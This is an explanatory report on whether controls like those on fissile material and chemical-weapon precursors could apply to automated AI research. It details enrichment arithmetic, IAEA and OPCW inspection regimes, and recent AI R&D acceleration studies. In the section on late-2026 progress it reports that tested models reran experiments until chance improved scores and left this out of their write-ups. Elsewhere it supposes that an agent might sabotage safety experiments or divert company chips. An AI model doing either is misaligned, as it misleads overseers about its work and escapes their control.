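# When controls on enabling technologies have worked, and whether automated AI research could be controlled the same way

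## What does it mean to control an enabling technology, and why is automated AI research called one?

An enabling technology is one whose main danger is that it makes other dangerous things easier or faster to produce. A gas centrifuge is not a weapon, but enough of them can enrich uranium to the purity a bomb requires, so governments try to control who may own them. They have also tried to control industrial chemicals that a chemist can turn into nerve agents and, during the Cold War, the machine tools, computers and other strategic goods that Western states wanted to keep from the Soviet bloc. The question of control has come up again with automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the engineering, experiments and idea generation that produce better AI systems.

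Controlling an enabling technology means regulating access to what makes a harm possible, rather than banning the harm itself. A treaty against poison gas or a law against computer break-ins concerns the final act and depends largely on deterrence. A control on an enabling technology applies several steps earlier. It may be a licence that a seller needs before shipping, a limit on quantities, a duty to admit inspectors or a refusal to sell. It can stop people whom no law would deter, because they never get the means. But it also burdens everyone who wants the technology for legitimate purposes, and most enabling technologies are dual use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses.

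Five features recur in explanations of why some past controls held:

- A physical chokepoint, which is an input or step that every route to the technology must pass through and that someone is able to deny. Whoever holds it can stop the whole activity by withholding one thing.
- Few suppliers. A handful of firms or states can agree on a rule and notice when one of them breaks it.
- A detectable signature, which is an observable trace, such as heat, isotopes, power demand or shipments, that reveals an activity. Cheating is riskier when it leaves evidence.
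- Modest civilian value. If few honest users want the technology, refusing it costs little and provokes little opposition.
- Slow diffusion, diffusion being the spread of a capability from its first holders to others. Slow spread leaves time to agree on rules while there are still few parties to bind.

Other conditions can undo these advantages. Foreign availability means that suppliers outside the control offer comparable goods in large enough quantities to defeat it, so it no longer matters that the controlled sellers are few. When a technology is deeply integrated into the civilian economy or military organisations, restricting it does more damage. Low distinguishability means that an observer cannot easily tell a harmful use from a permitted one, even when the activity is visible. All of these conditions affect verification, the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that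 another is keeping a rule.

### What counts as a control that worked

People who say that a control worked may mean that it prevented someone from getting the technology, delayed them, made the attempt more expensive, or made it visible to others. A control can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. For example, a ban on sales may double a buyer's costs but also lead them to buy in secret, so that nobody can count the purchases.

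Each claim also depends on a guess about what would have happened without the control. A country may have no bomb because export rules stopped it, or because its leaders never wanted one. To claim that a control delayed a programme by ten years, someone has to estimate when the programme would otherwise have finished. Claims about cost depend on what the buyer would have paid on an open market, and claims about visibility depend on what spies and satellites would have found without inspectors. Nobody can observe any of this directly, so historians can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether a control caused it.

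Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities gives developers time to establish safety practices before more developers reach the frontier and coordination gets harder. On this view, a control that everyone expects to fail eventually can still be worthwhile if someone uses the time.

### What automated AI research consists of

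Suppose the aim is to make a small language model learn more from the same text. An AI agent, a model that can run commands and use software tools over many steps, might propose changing the size of the corrections the language model makes as it trains. The agent writes the code, trains a small test model on a few chips, and compares that model's errors with those of the unmodified version. It then keeps or drops the change and proposes another. People may choose the goal and decide which results deserve an expensive large-scale trial, or leave some of that to the agent.

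Much of the field's ordinary work is like this. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI labs, describes AI research as mostly a grind for small and medium-sized gains in efficiency, and more rarely a search for entirely new approaches. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ranks the tasks from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and then coming up with ideas, to setting the direction of a research programme at the top. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work more finely into over sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. A legal rule would need a sharper boundary than any of these schemes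 provides.

OpenAI gave an example with its model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training settings, select the chips and run the script for Luna's post-training. Post-training refines a model after it has learned from its main body of text. An OpenAI employee later qualified the story, so it is better evidence that a model can run an existing research pipeline than that it can design one.

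The research loop needs models, chips, data and skilled people. The model that does the research is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. The model or its abilities can spread beyond its developer. Anyone can download and run the learned parameters of an open-weight model, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on some of the stronger model's abilities. Chips supply compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Engineers measure the total computation of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. How much compute the research loop needs is disputed.

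The loop produces some of its own data. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. People are the input that automation is meant to replace. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research puts the number of top human researchers behind the biggest innovations in the "double digits", whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of a model that matched them. Some of this replacement is already under way. OpenAI reported, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

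### How far it had come by late 2026

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in October 2026, reports a direct test of whether AI models can invent unaided. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) and no internet access, and were asked to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The point of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it.

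Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when compared at similar running times, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. A more generous figure for Sol is 35%, but that ignores how considerably its method slowed training. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol's left them out, so people had to check everything by hand. The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither matched its result, so putting a known idea into practice was evidently hard too.

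That is one task, scored one way, but other tests of independent work gave similar results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the original researchers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their research judgment was weak, and the researchers rejected both attempts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

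Measurements of people working with AI look very different. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with the help of a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Anthropic's own figures are larger but harder to interpret. The company reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the output of Anthropic's researchers had probably still more than doubled, if the code was as good as before, but others at METR disagree.

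METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the broadest estimate. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for some 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgment.

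That assessment was the largest single influence on *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast that the AI Futures Project published on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the acceleration that they now infer from METR's work had a probability of under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

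Their simple extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while a fuller model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. The methods rely on much of the same recent evidence, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. The group's record is also a reason for some caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

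The tests and the forecast conflict less than they appear to, because a model can double the speed of a skilled team while failing at the parts of the work that the team still does. Predicting whether models will soon be able to do those parts too requires extrapolation, and the companies' own warning thresholds do not settle the question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for the automation and acceleration of AI research as not reached.

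### Enabling technology or ordinary software progress?

The worry about automated AI research is what the resulting models can do, and how soon, rather than any harm from the research itself. Clymer and colleagues expect that fast automated improvement could produce dangerous skills in cyberattack and weapons development before governments had recognised them or prepared defences. It could also help such skills spread, since anyone who stole self-improving AI software would no longer need to recruit talented researchers. The paper's most serious threshold is the point where agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and a handful of people with generic technical skills.

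Automating AI research could also lead developers to lose control of AI systems. Toner and colleagues note that researchers already struggle to fully understand what these systems produce, and that automation would probably yield fewer outputs that people can follow and leave less time to review them. An agent with goals its developers did not intend could then sabotage safety experiments or use company chips for its own projects. Clymer and colleagues call the mechanisms of rapid self-improvement speculative and concede that wider access to AI can also strengthen defences.

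Other participants in the CSET workshop thought AI tools were less novel, comparing them to modern programming languages, which replaced machine code, or to spreadsheets, which replaced paper. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks, gives one reason to expect only moderate effects. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole process goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). When half the work runs ten times faster, the whole process runs about 1.8 times as fast, and even if that half took no time, the pace would only double. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic is therefore consistent with either a process near its maximum speed or one about to enter runaway acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,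 points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Diminishing returns could have a similar effect. Hyperdimensional considers cases in which automated researchers increase the yearly gain in efficiency tenfold, double it or raise it by only a fifth, and calls the tenfold case unlikely. The workshop report also describes a case in which progress is fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

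Skill at AI research may also fail to carry over to biology or manufacturing. Toner and colleagues attribute disagreement about this to differing views on how much data a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and how much it must rely on slow trial and error in the physical world. If skills carry over poorly, governments could act after companies automate their AI research but before it creates dangers outside them. This objection is weaker for hacking, which, like AI research, is largely a matter of software.

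Some analysts reject the comparison with weapons materials. CSIS, a Washington think tank, classes AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or computers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, whereas the value of AI increases gradually. Controls on something so widely useful are economically damaging. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* compares the online communities that share AI software to free machine shops where businesses make the parts they need, and warns that export controls would drive the innovation they support to other countries.

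A general-purpose technology can also be an enabling one, and automated AI research would qualify even without an intelligence explosion. If the pace of research doubled and stayed there, a hacking capability that was four years away would arrive in two. The size and speed of the effect matter more for deciding how burdensome a control is worth accepting. People disagree about both, and the CSET workshop concluded that new data may not settle the disagreement in advance, because each side can dismiss contrary results as a temporary obstacle or a temporary burst of progress. Its participants still broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios are possible and justify preparing now.

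## Why could fissile material be controlled?

Every nuclear weapon depends on a chain reaction in which neutrons split heavy atomic nuclei, and each split releases energy and more neutrons. The reaction needs fissile material, whose nuclei even slow neutrons can split. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, the two most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Hydrogen bombs also need fissile material, because a fission explosion has to trigger the fusion. A reactor can also turn thorium into uranium-233, which would work in a weapon, but making it requires the same sort of plant as making plutonium. In practice, anyone who wants a bomb must first obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

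Neither occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. These two isotopes, or forms of the same element, behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than 1%. Each machine separates them only slightly, so an enrichment plant sends the uranium through long chains of machines.

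Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. As a rule of thumb, a reactor makes about one gram a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 25-megawatt reactor needs most of a year to make 8 kg. The spent fuel containing the plutonium is radioactive enough to kill anyone who handles it, so workers have to chop it up and dissolve it by remote control behind thick shielding before they can extract the plutonium chemically. This process is called reprocessing.

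The chokepoint is enrichment and reprocessing. Many countries mine uranium, although AI Frontiers stresses that nuclear raw materials are finite and come from few places, and none of it will explode until someone has enriched or irradiated it. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are much rarer than mines. The cover of the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* shows the world's existing and planned sites on a single map.

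### How much work a bomb's worth of uranium takes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of material. Its safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235.

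Separative work measures how much separating a plant has to do to produce that. The physicist Paul Dirac first treated the problem in 1941, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*, by giving every mixture of isotopes a "value" that depends on its composition. Separative work is the value that the plant adds. Engineers count it in kilograms, or separative work units, and SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* warns that these are not units of energy. The formula is

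*W* = *P* · V(*p*) + *T* · V(*t*) − *F* · V(*f*), with V(*x*) = (1 − 2*x*) · ln((1 − *x*) / *x*)

where *P*, *T* and *F* are the masses of the product, the depleted leftovers (the tails) and the natural uranium fed in. The small letters are the fraction of uranium-235 in each. For one significant quantity at 90% enrichment, with tails of 0.3%, the calculation goes like this:

- The product weighs 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 kg.
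- All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out again in the product or the tails, so *F* = *P* × (*p* − *t*) / (*f* − *t*) = 27.8 × 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 6,060 kg of natural uranium. The tails are the remaining 6,035 kg.
- V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed.
- *W* is therefore about 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or roughly 5,360 units.

Six tonnes of uranium would fit in one shipping container. Enriching it to 90% would cost about $536,000 at $100 per unit of enrichment work, an illustrative price from an MIT class note. Most governments could afford this if a commercial plant were willing to do it for them.

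Most of the effort comes early, because the plant removes most of the unwanted uranium-238 at the start. In this example, six tonnes of natural uranium shrink to about 530 kg at 5% enrichment, which is typical of power-reactor fuel, then to 42 kg at 60% and 28 kg at 90%. By the same formula, reaching 5% takes about 71% of the separative work needed for 90%, and reaching 60% takes about 98%. A country with a stock of reactor fuel and an enrichment plant has therefore already done much of the work a bomb requires.

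The 25 kg and 8 kg thresholds are disputed. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that they are not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often take them for it. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut both thresholds by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. If the critics are right, a state could divert enough for a weapon without reaching the amount that inspections are designed to detect. Moore adds that the figures remain unchanged partly because halving the plutonium threshold would require about twice as many inspections, and the IAEA is chronically short of money.

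### How inspectors keep count

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons. All its other members promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, the checks the agency uses to verify that promise. Inspectors can raise an alarm, but they cannot seize anything or close a plant. The IAEA Safeguards Glossary describes the risk of early detection as the deterrent.

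A state must first declare to the agency all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and hand over the design of each facility, which inspectors use to decide where to measure. Mines and ore-processing plants are exempt from the full procedures, which begin once the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment.

Material accounting comes next. For each part of a plant, the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal the closing stock. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, weigh and measure items, and send samples to laboratories. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the sums never match exactly. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1% error, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A state could try to hide a slow theft within that error. The glossary also lists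 cruder methods, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another site for an inspection.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since inspectors last measured its contents, and the cameras record movements of equipment and fuel. Together they provide what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If it is lost, old measurements no longer prove anything about the present stock, and inspectors have to verify the stock again.

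Inspectors use environmental sampling to check for undeclared activities. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles of dust. Enrichment plants leak enough particles to reveal what they have been making. In January 2023, samples from Iran's plant at Fordow contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared production of only up to 60%.

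How often inspectors must come depends on how fast a state could turn stolen material into weapon parts. The agency's estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | as above | 1–3 weeks |
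| The same materials in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect a diversion of one significant quantity within a month.

These checks test whether a state's declaration is correct, but they are much weaker at showing whether it is complete, because inspectors spend their time at the places the state has told them about. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, to address this. A state that adopts it reports on more of its industry, including uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more locations. The agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use only after the state has done this.

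### The suppliers' lists

Inspection works better if few countries can build the plants, and two groups of exporting states try to limit how many can. The Zangger Committee, which first met in 1971, wrote a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and specially designed equipment. Exporting anything on the list to a state without nuclear weapons triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines date from 1978, has its own trigger list with stricter conditions on enrichment and reprocessing. It also has a list of dual-use goods, such as high-strength steel and certain machine tools.

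Neither group belongs to the IAEA or has the force of a treaty. AI Frontiers describes the arrangement as essentially an export cartel that gives some countries nuclear energy and keeps materials from others that want weapons. Such a cartel is vulnerable if buyers can get the same materials from suppliers outside it.

### Where the controls gave way

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, exposed a weakness in the control system before most of it existed. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. It had never joined the NPT, so inspectors had no general right to follow the plutonium. The weakness in the system was that the suppliers relied on a promise they could not check, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group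 in response. ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* still lists India, Israel and Pakistan as states outside the treaty with weapons programmes and uninspected facilities.

Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly found its declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraqi engineers had been secretly working on several enrichment methods, partly at the same site the agency had been visiting. One method used large electromagnets, a technique the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and few outsiders expected to see again. In 1990 Iraq had also planned to take the highly enriched fuel from its safeguarded research reactors and make a bomb before the inspectors noticed. The main failure was that Iraq's declaration was incomplete, which led to the Additional Protocol. Iraq had also bought much of its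 equipment openly as industrial goods, so the suppliers added a list of dual-use goods in 1992.

International inspectors detected North Korea's cheating, but governments failed to stop it. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples indicated several operations, and therefore more plutonium. North Korea refused access to two waste sites that could have settled the matter. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a weapon in 2006. Better measurements would not have helped, because no government was willing to do what was needed to make North Korea comply.

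The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan got around the suppliers' controls. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He took home centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that made the parts, and Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It had components made in countries with weak export laws and sent them through traders in Dubai. One manufacturer, a Malaysian company, said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Western governments stopped a shipment to Libya in October 2003, and Libya gave up its programme that December. By then the network had spent well over a decade selling equipment that the official suppliers thought only they could provide. The UN Security Council responded in 2004 by requiring every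 state to have export controls.

Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that it is relatively easy to notice when reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists cross borders in large numbers. This is fair for reactors and fuel, but Khan's customers received centrifuges as crates of metal parts, which were much harder to recognise.

Centrifuges also made enrichment plants harder to find. The first large plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The wartime diffusion building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about half a mile long. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect at the wall, and each machine achieves far more separation than a barrier. Diffusion uses around 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit, while a modern centrifuge uses around 50. Producing the 5,360 units in the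 example over a year would take a constant 1.5 megawatts by diffusion but only about 30 kilowatts with centrifuges, roughly the consumption of 25 American homes.

A diffusion plant gives off so much heat and uses so much power that it is hard to hide from satellites, whereas a centrifuge plant can look like a warehouse. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges in a converted building at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site, which outside analysts had watched for years. The engineers there said its capacity was 8,000 separative work units a year. If that was true, the hall could produce one and a half significant quantities annually.

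### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced uranium enriched to 60%. It had 440.9 kg of this material on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest from operating records. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. Iran had already done almost all the enrichment work needed to make it weapons-grade.

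The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September and declared that agreement over in November. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), from late February, records that inspectors had returned to all 13 sites that had not been bombed, except a power station in the early stages of construction. They had no access to the bombed sites. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%.

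The agency therefore cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, in what form or where. It does not know whether enrichment has resumed. It had already lost track of the centrifuges in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them. Iran also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next morning, but the bombing began and the visit did not happen. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency admitted in November that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

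Satellite pictures are a poor substitute for access. In February they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Western powers believe that most of the 60% stock is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March that a significant amount was probably in those tunnels. These are informed guesses, because by November 2026 the agency had gone 17 months without checking the material, and it aims to check such material every month.

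Iran and Western governments blame each other for the halt in inspections. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency monitoring could not proceed under the threat of further attack. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, because it fears that what inspectors learn could help its enemies. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) quotes the United States, Britain, France and Germany as replying that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

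The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so Iran can probably enrich less than before. But it would not need much capacity to enrich its 60% uranium to 90%. By the formula above, doing this for one significant quantity requires about 130 units of work. A hundred centrifuges, each doing five units a year, could finish that in about three months. A plant of that size would be very hard to spot from above, and nobody outside Iran can rule out that one exists. Before the attacks, inspectors at least knew where the uranium was.

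### A small and separable civilian use

The controls placed little burden on civilians because few of them need the dangerous material. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to a few per cent. Research reactors and medical isotope production use small amounts of more highly enriched uranium. Iran's research reactor in Tehran, for example, runs on uranium enriched to 20%. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partners receive fuel and agree not to enrich. A country that accepts such terms still gets its electricity. Most of the world could cope even with losing nuclear power altogether, since it supplies less than a tenth of global energy, according to AI Frontiers.

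Klyman and Piliero go too far when they call reprocessing unique to bomb-making. It began in the American weapons programme, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it later found civilian uses when people wrongly feared that cheap uranium would run short. Civilian and military uses of enrichment are even harder to separate, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and making the fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Uranium enriched to 90% has little civilian use, but countries have good civilian reasons to own a plant that can produce it. This is why so many disputes, including the one with Iran, have been about the right to own an enrichment plant.

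Naval reactor fuel is another exception. Some submarine reactors use highly enriched uranium, and the standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection to use it for military purposes other than weapons, as long as the state first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

The other great advantage of fissile material is that inspectors can weigh it and compare the result with a threshold. They can measure it the same way even if they disagree about whether the threshold should be 25 kg or 3 kg. This alone does not explain why so few states have nuclear weapons, because most governments never wanted a bomb. But it gave early warning in North Korea, and in June 2025 it allowed the IAEA to state the size of Iran's most dangerous stock to a tenth of a kilogram. The IAEA had no such figure for Iran's centrifuges, which inspectors had not been able to count for more than four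 years.

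## How are weapons chemicals controlled when industry needs them?

Factories all over the world need the chemicals that armies have used to make poison gas, whereas few civilians need uranium enriched to 90%. A precursor is a chemical used to make another chemical. The precursors of mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, and of nerve agents such as sarin, which paralyse the breathing muscles, are also used to make inks, plastics, pesticides and flame retardants.

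Thiodiglycol is a typical case. Textile printers dissolve dyes in it, and NCATS, a US government research centre, lists ballpoint ink, pesticides, plasticisers and rubber among its other uses. The liquid does little harm. In *Toxicity assessment of thiodiglycol* (2005), the dose that killed half of a group of rats was above 5 grams per kilogram of body weight. But a single chemical step turns it into mustard gas. The Christian Science Monitor's *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (1988) reproduced a trade-magazine advertisement for it. By then Iraq had spent years using mustard gas in its war with Iran.

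### A ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. It created an inspection agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. It counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless the owner intends them for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A dye works can legally own a drum of thiodiglycol, but the drum is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to make mustard gas from it. Quantity can be evidence of intention, since a small printing company that buys several hundred tonnes of thiodiglycol probably wants it for something other than printing.

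The rule also covers chemicals that nobody has listed, or even invented. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists because water companies and plastics makers use so much of it. The 2018 chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which Flatoff mentions in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), still breached the treaty. However, inspectors cannot see what an owner intends. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar ban and no inspectors, but the chemical treaty also requires governments to count the substances on its lists.

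### Three schedules

The treaty sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules. According to UK government inspection guidance (2016), a chemical's schedule depends roughly on how much commercial use it has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare.

- Schedule 1 contains the warfare agents themselves and their closest precursors, which have little or no peaceful use. A member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection against attack.
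- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with moderate commercial use, including thiodiglycol and a phosphorus-based flame retardant that is also a nerve-agent precursor.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in very large quantities. One is phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that now goes into plastics. Another is methyldiethanolamine, which the Stimson Center describes as an ingredient of building materials and inkjet ink, and which is also a precursor of a nitrogen-based mustard agent.

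Other plants that make organic chemicals also have to report, even if none of their products is on a schedule, because many could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

A site must declare its activities if it handles more than a set quantity in a year, and inspectors may visit if it handles more than a second, usually higher, quantity. For Schedule 2, the inspection thresholds come from the treaty text reproduced by FAS, and the declaration thresholds are a tenth of those, according to UK government guidance (2025). For Schedule 3, the declaration threshold comes from the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) and the inspection threshold from India's treaty office, the NACWC. The site and inspection counts below are from the OPCW's annual report (2025).

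| Category | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above (per year) | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | almost any production | all declared facilities | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

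Thiodiglycol is in the least restricted part of Schedule 2, so a site must declare it only if it handles more than one tonne, and inspectors can visit only if it handles more than ten. Ten tonnes of thiodiglycol is enough to make more than ten tonnes of mustard gas. The thresholds are therefore low enough to reveal preparations for a war, but a terrorist group could do great harm with far smaller amounts.

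### Routine and challenge inspections

Routine inspections check whether a site's declaration is accurate and its activities are consistent with the treaty. The OPCW gives a Schedule 2 site at least 48 hours' notice. Inspectors then tour the plant, compare production records with what they see, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can take samples, but did so in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

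Like the nuclear inspectors, chemical weapons inspectors go to places that the state has declared. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, which are meant for places the state has not declared. According to the American rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, these can take place at any facility or location under the jurisdiction of any member. A member accused by another has no right to refuse the inspection, although it can cover sensitive equipment or restrict access to particular rooms. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

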